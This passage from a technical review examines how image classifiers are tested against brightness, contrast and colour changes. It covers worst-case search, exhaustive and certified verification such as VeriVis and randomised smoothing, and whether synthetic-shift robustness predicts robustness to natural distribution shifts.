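A model's true worst-case score may be lower than the lowest score a search finds, so a model can look robust only because the search ended too early. Two worst-case scores are comparable only if they come from the same list of operations, the same number of steps and the same amount of searching. Even then, testing each model on the tuples found for the other is worthwhile, because one search may have found a harmful tuple that the other missed.

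The score also depends on a single tuple. Suppose model A drops to 10% accuracy on one tuple in a million and stays above 90% on the rest, while model B drops to 40% on half of them. Model A's worst-case accuracy is lower, but nearly everybody should prefer it unless someone is deliberately looking for that tuple. The spread of accuracies over random tuples would show the difference, and a random search already produces it.

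A tuple reported only as "five steps, 17.4%" is of little use to a developer, because some of the steps may not matter. Removing each step in turn and measuring again takes five more evaluations and shows which steps hurt the model. The developer can then look at a few of the transformed images and decide whether the system will ever receive anything like them.

### Other ways of searching

Bayesian optimisation is meant for cases where each evaluation is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the accuracies measured so far, which gives a predicted accuracy and an uncertainty for every untested setting. A common rule is to test the setting with the largest expected improvement,

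$$\mathrm{EI}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ A_{\min} - A(m))\right],$$

where $A_{\min}$ is the lowest accuracy so far and the average runs over the statistical model's predictions for $A(m)$. Say the record is 60%. One setting has a predicted accuracy of 58% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and another 65% with a standard deviation of 12. The expected improvements are 2.0 and 2.7 points (assuming normal distributions), so the second setting is the better one to try, although it will probably turn out milder.

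*Automated Testing of AI Models* (2021) uses the technique to find added noise that changes a classifier's answer. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) uses it to choose starting points for transformations of 3D objects, which gradient steps then refine. The technique should suit a search over a few continuous magnitudes, such as brightness and contrast, where similar settings give similar accuracies. It fits tuples less naturally, because solarisation is not close to greyscale in any obvious sense.

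A tester who can see inside the model can search faster by calculating how a tiny change in each magnitude would affect the model's error (the gradient), then adjusting the magnitudes to increase that error. ReColorAdv, which *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes briefly, takes a similar approach. It learns a colour function for an image and applies it to every pixel, so pixels that had the same colour still match afterwards. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) combines random trials with gradients from a substitute model for when the tester can't see inside the real one. Both methods choose changes separately for each image. Finding one shift for all images would require averaging gradients over the test set, and solarisation would be difficult to search this way because its output jumps at the threshold.

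Coverage-guided testing, an idea from software engineering, keeps a transformed image if it activates parts of the network that earlier tests left inactive, in the hope that new internal states will reveal new failures. This can make the tests more varied, but it requires access to the network's internals, and coverage does not measure how low accuracy can fall.

Recent work has moved towards searching for several kinds of failure at once. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) searches for the smallest local changes that make an object detector fail, with random search as the baseline. It also checks for inconsistent behaviour when the prediction is still correct. Searching for damage and mildness together seems sensible for photometric tests too, because the mildest tuple that takes a model below 50% is usually more informative than the most destructive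 one.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compares changes optimised for a single image, changes optimised for several images at once, and changes optimised for several images with an explanation method guiding the mutations. All three had the same search budget, and the guided version had the highest median success rate, at 70%. The study also repeated its comparison with an unguided search 30 times, which gives a much better estimate of how chance affects the results than three or six runs would.

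*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) searches over written editing instructions for an image generator, covering background, weather, material and colour. It reports that an instruction found for one image often works on others of the same class, and in some cases on other network architectures. This suggests that many weaknesses belong to the class or the model rather than the individual image, as a search for shared transformations assumes. However, an instruction such as "Make it rusty" has no magnitude, and the generator may change other things along with the colour, so a failure is harder to trace to its cause than one at a contrast factor of 0.6.

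## Proofs and exhaustive checks over a whole range of magnitudes

A search over a range of magnitudes can find a model's failures but can't prove that there are none. A model that labels a photograph correctly at contrast factors of 0.979 and 1.021 could still get it wrong at 1.003, and a finer grid only makes the gaps smaller. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of an attacker who tries a million angles between 0° and 90° and fails at both 30° and 30.00009°, but might still succeed at an angle between those two.

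For a single photometric transformation of an 8-bit image, a tester can often check a whole range of magnitudes by running the model on every image the range can produce. Otherwise, the tester needs a mathematical proof that covers the whole range.

### Counting the pictures

A solarisation threshold of 128.2 inverts the same pixel values as one of 128.9. Only the whole-number thresholds from 0 to 256 differ, so there are 257 possible results for any picture. There are 511 whole-number additions to a colour channel, from −255, which turns the whole channel to 0, to 255, which turns it all to 255.

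Contrast factors take a little more work. Fix the mean grey $m$ and raise the factor $f$ steadily from 0. The output for a given input value starts at $m$ and moves in one direction until it reaches 0 or 255, so it can change at most 255 times. With 256 input values there are at most

$$256 \times 255 = 65{,}280$$

changes, and therefore at most 65,281 different lookup tables. The bound is generous. With a mean of 128 and factors from 0.6 to 1.4, there are fewer than 12,000.

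Exhaustive testing can take relatively few predictions. Volpi and Murino tested 30 additions per channel between −120 and 120, and testing all 241 would take about eight times as many predictions. If their 20 solarisation thresholds from 0 to 20 were evenly spaced, they missed only one of the 21 possible results, the one for a threshold of 1.

Exhaustive checking takes much more computation when shifts are combined. Shifting red, green and blue independently gives 511³ results, or about 133 million per picture. This count assumes that pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. If the software passes decimals straight to the network, the magnitudes form a continuum again.

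### VeriVis

In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) built VeriVis, a tool that works out which magnitudes give distinct images, generates all of those images and runs the model on each. It needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the network's structure. They applied it to six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services and four networks that steer a car.

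Two of their twelve transformations are photometric. Their "contrast" multiplies every pixel value by a gain, as Pillow's brightness operation does, and their "brightness" adds the same constant to every value. They tested gains from 0.5 to 2, with at most 32,512 distinct settings, and constants from −100 to 100, with 200 settings. A classifier failed the test if its top prediction differed from the one for the original image, and a steering network failed if its output changed by more than 0.1.

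Across ten photographs, the ImageNet classifiers failed on average at 22 to 43 of the 200 constants and at about 3,200 to 8,600 of the gains. The commercial services failed at 25 to 100 of the constants, though some of those failures may be harmless swaps between similar tags. Ten photographs is a small sample, and all these systems date from 2017 or earlier, so the figures are no guide to current systems.

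When Pei and colleagues blurred a photograph, one classifier, MobileNet, tended to fail once the blur passed a certain size. When they changed a photograph's brightness, they saw no obvious pattern in which brightness constants made it fail. Anyone who reads a breaking point off a coarse sweep assumes that accuracy falls steadily beyond it. That assumption may be nearly true for an average over thousands of pictures, but it is evidently unsafe for a single one.

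Pei and colleagues also report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a gradient-based search. VeriVis lists every failing setting, so it is bound to find more violations than a search that looks for a few. The ratio is therefore little evidence of which method is better at finding at least one failure. When an exhaustive check finds no violations for an image, it proves that none exist in the tested range. On average, 31.7% of images passed completely, but this figure comes from tests of smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection, not brightness or contrast.

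On a laptop, checking one photograph with the VGG-19 network took 5 seconds for the constants and 225 seconds for the gains. Checking every combination of constant and gain would require repeating the 225-second check for each of the 200 constants, for a total of 6.5 million pictures and 12.5 hours per photograph.

### Bounding the network's outputs

Mohapatra and colleagues start from a network that gives each class $j$ a score $f_j$. For a picture $x$ that the network assigns to class $c$, they look for the largest $\delta$ for which they can prove

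$$\min_{|\epsilon| \le \delta}\ \min_{j \ne c}\ \big[f_c(g(x,\epsilon)) - f_j(g(x,\epsilon))\big] > 0,$$

where $g(x,\epsilon)$ is the picture after a transformation of magnitude $\epsilon$, and $\epsilon = 0$ changes nothing. If the inequality holds, class $c$ wins at every magnitude up to $\delta$, including all those between the points of any grid.

A proof that works out how far each pixel can move and then lets all the pixels vary independently can fail even when the network is robust, because it ignores how the transformation changes the pixels together. For example, suppose a toy network answers "dog" whenever pixel B is brighter than pixel A, and a picture has A = 0.3 and B = 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the same constant between −0.2 and 0.2 to both pixels leaves B ahead by 0.3, so the answer stays "dog". But if the pixels vary separately, A can be as high as 0.5 while B is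 as low as 0.4, and the proof fails.

Mohapatra and colleagues keep the pixels tied together by writing the transformation as extra layers at the front of the network. The extended network takes the magnitude as its input instead of the picture. Contrast and brightness, for example, become

$$g(x, \epsilon_c, \epsilon_b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1), \qquad z = (1+\epsilon_c)\,x + \epsilon_b,$$

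where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is a function that ordinary networks already use. The subtraction clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, so this certificate includes clipping. They write hue, saturation and lightness in a similar way.

Existing verification software can then propagate the interval of magnitudes through the network. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. If $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$, which gives 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the true value is 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Splitting the interval of $z$ at 0 removes this error, because ReLU is a straight line on each side. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore divide the range of magnitudes into pieces and certify each one.

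For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average certified hue shift was 108°. A grid search found the first failures at 118° on average, leaving a gap of only about 10° in which robustness was neither proved nor disproved. When pixels were treated as independent, the certified shift was 0.4°. For lightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, the same network's certified change averaged 0.273, compared with failures at 0.303.

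The networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 models classified only 60 to 70% of unaltered images correctly. The experiments also used randomly chosen target classes, so the averages seem to describe how far an image can change without being classified as one particular wrong class, which is a weaker guarantee than the formula above. Failing to get a certificate doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable, since the bounds may have been too loose.

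### Smoothing over the magnitudes

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) shows a base network many copies of a picture with randomly varied contrast and brightness, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the base network.

The argument is easiest to follow for brightness alone, as an added constant. Let the random constants have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If someone has already added $b$ to the picture, the vote runs over constants centred on $b$ instead of 0. Most of the draws are ones that could have occurred anyway, so the vote can't change much. If the top answer wins a share $p_A$ of the original draws, its share after the shift is at least

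$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{|b|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\tau = 0.4$ and $p_A = 0.9$, a shift of 0.4 (102 steps out of 255) leaves a share of at least 61%, still a majority. To certify that shift, the answer has to win more than 84% of the original draws.

Contrast complicates this. Li and colleagues define the joint transformation as $e^k(x+b)$, where $e^k$ is the contrast factor. Flattening a picture makes the random brightness constants larger in comparison with what is left of it, so they first have to convert $p_A$ into a lower bound $\tilde p_A$ for the changed noise:

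$$\tilde p_A = \begin{cases} 2\,\Phi\!\left(e^k\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1+p_A}{2}\right)\right) - 1 & k \le 0,\\[4pt] 2 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(e^k\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \tfrac{p_A}{2}\right)\right) & k > 0.\end{cases}$$

If $\tilde p_B$ is the matching upper bound for the runner-up and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the random $k$, the answer can't change as long as

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{k}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{b}{e^{-k}\tau}\right)^2} < \tfrac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_B)\right).$$

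With $\sigma = \tau = 0.4$ and no brightness shift, certifying a contrast factor of 1.4 requires about 86% of the draws, while certifying a factor of 0.6 requires 99.4%. Low contrast is therefore much harder to certify, whether or not low-contrast images are harder for the network to classify.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guarantee that covers the whole range. The table gives it in percent, along with accuracy under the strongest attacks Li and colleagues tried. The ordinary networks had clean accuracies of 98.6% on MNIST, 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet.

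| Images | Brightness | Contrast | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50% | none | 98.2 | 98.2 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±40% | none | 87.0 | 87.4 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | ±40% | none | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| MNIST | ±50% | ±50% | 97.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±40% | ±40% | 82.4 | 85.8 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet | ±40% | ±40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |

The attacks choose a separate change for each picture. In the last row, the smoothed classifier's true accuracy against the worst such choice lies between 61.4%, the lower bound from the proof, and 68.4%, the upper bound from the attack. The lower bound also holds for a search that applies one shared transformation to every picture.

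These figures are impressive for ImageNet, but they depend on sampling and on how the networks were trained. Li and colleagues used 500 pictures per data set, so 70.0% has a standard error of about 2 points. For each picture, they estimated the vote from 100,000 draws, with a 0.1% chance of error, so the certificate is statistical rather than a strict proof. They had also trained the base networks on randomly transformed pictures.

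The certificate assumes that the transformation doesn't clip, which is the most awkward condition for photometric tests. The proof needs two successive shifts to equal one combined shift, and clipping breaks that. The certificate therefore covers a brightened, unclipped array of decimals, but not necessarily the brightened photograph a user would upload. This also makes comparisons with interval bounds uneven. Li and colleagues report at most 74% certified accuracy on MNIST for the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, with a contrast range of only ±5% and brightness of ±50%, but that method handles clipping.

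### Larger models and other transformations

Verification software has improved considerably since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose benchmarks include VGG-16 and a vision transformer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, still encloses a network's functions between straight lines, but it tightens the lines by optimisation, splits the problem where the bounds are loose and runs on graphics processors. Because Mohapatra and colleagues turned photometric changes into ordinary network layers, such tools could in principle certify robustness to those changes in larger networks too.

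In the contest, a wrong verdict loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, a sensible ratio for software meant to provide certainty. However, Ladner and colleagues warn that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, while networks compute with limited precision. When two classes are nearly tied, the exact and limited-precision results can differ. An exhaustive check avoids this problem because it runs the actual software.

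*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts the possible outputs of multimodal models that generate text into a finite set of classes, so that smoothing can be applied to them. According to the paper, the standard method needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) widens the family of image changes to three-dimensional camera movements and tests a runway classifier. Neither paper certifies a range of brightness or contrast.

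### What a certificate covers

Every certificate here applies to particular pictures, one family of transformations and one range of magnitudes. The 70.0% for ImageNet means that about 350 of 500 photographs keep their correct label under any unclipped brightness shift of up to 40%. Someone with a new photograph has to run the procedure again. The result doesn't cover a gamma curve or a red tint, which shifts only one channel.

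Natural shifts are even further outside what the theorem covers. Brightness and contrast have two parameters, so the certified versions of a photograph form a two-dimensional surface in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each number in the image. A photograph of another street, taken with another camera, will almost certainly not be on the surface formed from any test photograph, so the theorem does not apply to it, however wide the certified range.

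Robustness may still carry over in practice, but the evidence in *TSS* is mixed even for synthetic changes. Li and colleagues took networks trained for certification against blur, shifts in position, brightness and contrast, and tested them on the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, such as fog and snow. On CIFAR-10-C these networks scored 67.4%, against 53.9% for ordinary networks and 65.6% for networks trained with AugMix. On ImageNet-C they scored 21.9%, against 18.3% for ordinary networks and 25.7% for AugMix. The ImageNet network trained with AugMix had a certified accuracy of 0.0% on the combined transformations, compared with 32.8% for the one trained for certification.

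## Whether robustness to these transformations predicts robustness to natural shifts

A proof or a sweep covers altered copies of photographs that people have already labelled. To find out whether a good score on these copies carries over to new photographs, researchers score many models on both a synthetic shift and a natural one, then calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree. If they agree closely, a test on transformed images can replace a test on newly collected images, which takes much more work.

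The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If model $i$ scores $s_i$ on the synthetic shift and $n_i$ on the natural one, and $\bar s$ and $\bar n$ are the averages over all models, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(n_i - \bar n)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (n_i - \bar n)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear trend and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit on the other score accounts for, so when $r$ is 0.5, the fit accounts for a quarter of the variation.

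For photometric changes, researchers have reported values from −0.61 to 0.96. Much of the disagreement comes down to whether they allowed for clean accuracy.

### How clean accuracy distorts the comparison

A model that is better at recognising objects tends to score higher on every test, altered or not. Here are four invented models, with accuracies in percent:

| Model | Clean | Synthetic shift | Natural shift |
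|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 42 | 46 |
| 2 | 70 | 48 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 58 | 70 |
| 4 | 90 | 72 | 76 |

The correlation of 0.94 between the last two columns is not strong evidence that the synthetic test predicts the natural one, because both accuracies rise with clean accuracy. The best-fit lines against clean accuracy put synthetic accuracy 20 points below it and natural accuracy 12 points below it. Models 1 and 4 are 2 points above the synthetic line and 2 points below the natural line, while models 2 and 3 are 2 points below the synthetic line and 2 points above the natural line. After controlling for clean accuracy, the correlation is −1.

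*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% under a shift, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still gets more of the shifted pictures right, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14.

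Their measure, effective robustness, is accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy one would expect from a model with the same clean accuracy. For a model $f$,

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift and $\beta$ is the expected value. To get $\beta$, they fit a straight line to ordinary models, meaning those with no special treatment for robustness and no extra training data. They fit it on the logit scale:

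$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = a\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit scale stretches both ends of the percentage range. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41, while going from 89% to 99%, which removes ten of every eleven errors, is a step of 2.5. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the straightest lines.

Suppose the fit gives $a = 1$ and $b = -0.6$. A model with 80% clean accuracy should then get 68.7% under the shift, and one with 90% should get 83.2%. The two models above have effective robustness of +6.3 and −7.2 points.

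A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse on clean images, as long as its accuracy under the shift falls by less than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is a modified model's accuracy under the shift minus that of the original model. On one set of video frames, networks trained to withstand tiny worst-case pixel changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness. On average, those versions were therefore less accurate on the frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

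### A test of 204 models

Taori and colleagues collected 204 ready-trained ImageNet models and ran them in 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They count 78 standard models, 86 with some measure to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data than usual. (These add up to 194, ten short of the total.) Their natural test sets were:

- ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.
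- ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which consist of video frames. Each has two scores. Anchor accuracy uses one chosen frame per clip, while worst-frame accuracy counts a clip as right only if the model is right on that frame and on up to 20 similar frames around it.
- ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 had got wrong.

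People had checked the labels in all of these test sets, so a perfect classifier would lose no accuracy. People are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set, so harder pictures do not explain the models' losses there.

Among standard models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on the new photographs well. The fitted line has an $r^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for those of YTBB-Robust. Non-standard models also stay close to these lines. On ImageNetV2, nearly all have an effective robustness between −1.5 and 1.5 points. One of the best models was trained on 300 million images, yet its accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, compared with an expected 8.6.

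To test whether synthetic shifts predict these small differences, Taori and colleagues computed each model's effective robustness on every shift and correlated the results, excluding the standard models that define the lines. Average accuracy over all the image corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. That accounts for about 6% of the variation, so a model's corruption score is almost no help in predicting whether it will do better on new photographs than its original ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

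Few of those corruptions are photometric, though. Only 20 of the 38 in the study are different operations, because most appear twice, once for images saved to disk and once for images altered in memory. Brightness, contrast, saturation and greyscale account for 7 of the 38, and the rest include noise, blur and simulated weather. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that a poor average doesn't rule out a good individual predictor.

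### The photometric rows

An appendix to the study lists the correlations one operation at a time. Here are the photometric ones, with the overall average for comparison (it comes out at 0.25 in this list instead of 0.24):

| Operation | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Vid, anchor | ImageNet-Vid, worst frame | YTBB, anchor | YTBB, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, on disk | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
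| Brightness, in memory | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Saturation, on disk | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Saturation, in memory | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Contrast, on disk | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.61 | 0.05 | −0.54 |
| Contrast, in memory | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.61 | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Greyscale, in memory | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
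| All corruptions, average | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Robustness to the on-disk versions of brightness and saturation predicts robustness to ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet better than anything else in the appendix, including every kind of noise, blur and weather. This is the study's best evidence for using photometric tests as a proxy for natural shifts, but it is modest, since a correlation of 0.56 leaves 69% of the variation unexplained. With about 120 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.42 to 0.67, and it should be wider because many of the models are ResNet-50 variants and so are not independent.

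For video, however, the overall average predicts robustness at least as well as brightness does on anchor frames, and far better than any photometric operation does on worst frames. No predictor works on ImageNet-A, probably because of how the dataset was built. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to pick the images score close to chance, while among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit two separate lines to the results.

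A correlation between the two scores also does not mean that improving one would improve the other. Models trained on brightness or saturation changes had no significant effective robustness on the new photographs (see the next section).

The correlation also depends on which models are included. Across all the non-standard models, average corruption robustness had a correlation of 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The correlation was 0.76 among those that used robustness techniques other than training against worst-case pixel changes.

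### What the disk effect implies

The on-disk rows use the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs. For the in-memory rows, Taori and colleagues altered the images with their own code and passed them directly to the model. They kept the two sets separate because earlier work had found that JPEG compression can greatly affect accuracy, much as Geirhos and colleagues found in their contrast experiment.

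Removing the files weakens the result considerably. For brightness, the correlation with ImageNetV2 falls from 0.56 to 0.34, so the share of variation explained drops from 31% to 12%. The correlation with ObjectNet falls from 0.48 to 0.11.

The same pattern holds for operations unrelated to brightness. Taori and colleagues tested 18 corruptions both on disk and in memory. The on-disk versions correlate more strongly with ImageNetV2 for all 18, and with ObjectNet for 17. Something about the saved files therefore seems to affect the score. Tolerance of JPEG compression can't be the whole explanation, because the JPEG corruption by itself has a correlation of less than 0.1 with ImageNetV2. The two versions come from different code and may also differ in strength or in how they resize the images.

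Whatever the cause, a tester who applies a brightness factor in memory should expect the lower figures, because the higher ones are specific to one set of files.

### Why contrast has a negative sign

Models that beat expectations at low contrast tend to fall short of them on the worst frame of a clip (correlation −0.61). On anchor frames from the same clips, the correlation is 0.14 or 0.17, so the negative sign depends on scoring the worst frame and doesn't show that contrast robustness is bad for video.

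The negative correlation between contrast robustness and frame consistency probably comes from networks trained against tiny worst-case pixel changes. These networks are unusually consistent from frame to frame, but Taori and colleagues note that they are less robust to changes such as lower contrast. A group like this is enough to make the correlation across all models negative, even if the two scores are unrelated within every type of model. Fog also reduces contrast, and robustness to it has correlations of −0.59 and −0.64 with the same video score, as one would expect if this explanation is right.

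On this reading, the sign of the relationship reflects the mix of models in the study and doesn't imply that making one model more robust to low contrast would make it less stable on video.

### Correlations of 0.95 on video

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, had reached a much more encouraging conclusion a year earlier. They took 56,209 anchor frames from YouTube clips and trained 12 network architectures to classify the object in each frame into one of 23 classes. They trained each architecture twice, once from scratch and once starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. Training used no colour changes, so the colour tests were new to all 24 models.

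They then tested each model on the five frames before and the five frames after every anchor, at 15 frames per second, and on ten synthetic distortions at five strengths. If $d$ is a distortion or a step to a neighbouring frame, $x$ the anchor and $y$ its label, their robustness score is

$$R_d(f) = P\big(f(d(x)) = y \,\big|\, f(x) = y\big),$$

the chance that the model is right after the change, given that it was right before. Take the earlier example of 10,000 pictures, of which a model gets 8,000 right before a transformation, then loses 600 and gains 200. It scores 7,400 out of 8,000, or 92.5%. The 200 gains don't count.

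Across the 24 models, these were the correlations with robustness to neighbouring frames:

| Distortion | Correlation with video robustness |
|---|---|
| Small shift in position | 0.97 |
| Saturation | 0.96 |
| Hue | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 0.93 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 |

Gu and colleagues concluded that small shifts in position and colour distortions are good proxies for natural robustness when no suitable videos are available. In their appendix, Taori and colleagues report correlations of only about 0.15 to 0.55 between robustness to brightness and saturation changes and robustness on the video sets.

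Taori and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is clean accuracy. Counting only the anchors that a model got right corrects for this only partly. Suppose a weak model classifies 70% of those anchors correctly by a wide margin and 30% by a narrow one, while a strong model's split is 90% and 10%. If any small change makes each model misclassify half of its narrow-margin anchors, the weak model scores 85% and the strong one 95%. The scores are the same for neighbouring frames and for a colour shift, so the two tests correlate perfectly even though they measure only general ability.

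The way Gu and colleagues chose their models makes this worse. Models trained from scratch had accuracies between 72.5% and 80.4%, and those that started from ImageNet had between 83.9% and 88.7%, with a gap in between. Two separate groups can produce a high correlation by themselves. If the scores are unrelated within each group and the group averages are $g$ standard deviations apart on both tests, pooling two groups of equal size gives

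$$r = \frac{(g/2)^2}{(g/2)^2 + 1},$$

which is already 0.9 for $g = 6$. Correlations for the two groups separately would be more informative than the pooled ones.

The second explanation is that the data differed. Gu and colleagues used the YouTube collection as it was. Taori and colleagues used sets in which human experts had checked that the object in each sequence stayed in view, matched its label and wasn't too blurry. Without that check, some apparent errors on neighbouring frames may occur because the object has moved out of shot. One study also averages scores over neighbouring frames, while the other takes the worst.

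The accuracy explanation seems more convincing, because Gu and colleagues themselves found that more accurate models were more robust to neighbouring frames and to colour changes. Their result is still useful for choosing among ordinary models, since a saturation test will probably rank them for video much as real clips would. But clean accuracy could give a similar ranking without transforming any images.

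A colour shift is also unlikely to closely imitate the change from one video frame to the next. Between frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any single pixel value averaged 213 out of 255. When an object moves slightly, a pixel at its edge can go from black to white although a viewer sees almost no difference. Photometric changes leave edges where they are, which may be why the shift in position was the best predictor of all.

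### Broader sets of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked which selection of corruptions predicts natural robustness best. They began with 40 corruptions and measured how far each pair overlaps, that is, how much training on one helps with the other. Let $R_c(m)$ be the accuracy of network $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. If $m_0$ is an ordinary network, $m_1$ one trained on corruption 1 and $m_2$ one trained on corruption 2, the overlap is

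$$O_{1,2} = \max\left(0,\ \frac12\left[\frac{R_2(m_1) - R_2(m_0)}{R_2(m_2) - R_2(m_0)} + \frac{R_1(m_2) - R_1(m_0)}{R_1(m_1) - R_1(m_0)}\right]\right).$$

Suppose an ordinary network keeps 60% of its accuracy on low-contrast images, a network trained on contrast changes keeps 90%, and one trained on brightness changes keeps 81%. Brightness training then adds 21 points, which is 0.7 times the 30 points added by contrast training. If contrast training provides 0.4 times the benefit of brightness training on brightened images, the overlap is the average of 0.7 and 0.4, or 0.55.

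Each corruption has a list of 40 overlaps, and a clustering algorithm used these lists to sort the corruptions into six groups. Five groups make intuitive sense: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture. Photometric transformations therefore belong to at least two families, with brightness and contrast in one and colour changes in the other.

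To check the corruption groups, Laugros and colleagues correlated the accuracy losses of 21 ImageNet models under every pair of corruptions. The average correlation was 0.67 for pairs within a group and 0.10 for pairs from different groups. Robustness to contrast changes is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to hue changes. Gu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between brightness and hue, but their 24 models fell into two accuracy clusters, which could make almost any two tests correlate.

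Laugros and colleagues drew 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs and correlated each one with five natural test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch (a set of drawings).

| Groups represented | Corruptions per group | Total corruptions | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
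| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | | 15 | 0.702 |

The first three rows all have six corruptions, so the rise in correlation from 0.668 to 0.716 comes from covering more groups. Adding corruptions within the six groups raises it to 0.748. Six well-spread corruptions gave a slightly higher correlation than the 15 in ImageNet-C. Balance also helped, since the correlation for 12-corruption benchmarks fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions to make some groups much larger than others.

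A purely photometric benchmark would cover little beyond the lighting and colour groups, like the narrow design in the first row. That row averages over all pairs of groups, so the result for lighting with colour could be better or worse than 0.668. Still, the trend suggests that adding blur, noise and spatial changes would do more to predict performance on new photographs than adding more levels of brightness.

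These correlations look much stronger than the 0.24 reported by Taori and colleagues, but Laugros and colleagues did not use effective robustness. Their score is clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy. They say that this score requires models of comparable clean accuracy and that their models meet the condition. Yet their models range from a ResNet-18 to a large network trained on Instagram pictures, and Taori and colleagues report clean accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2% for those two.

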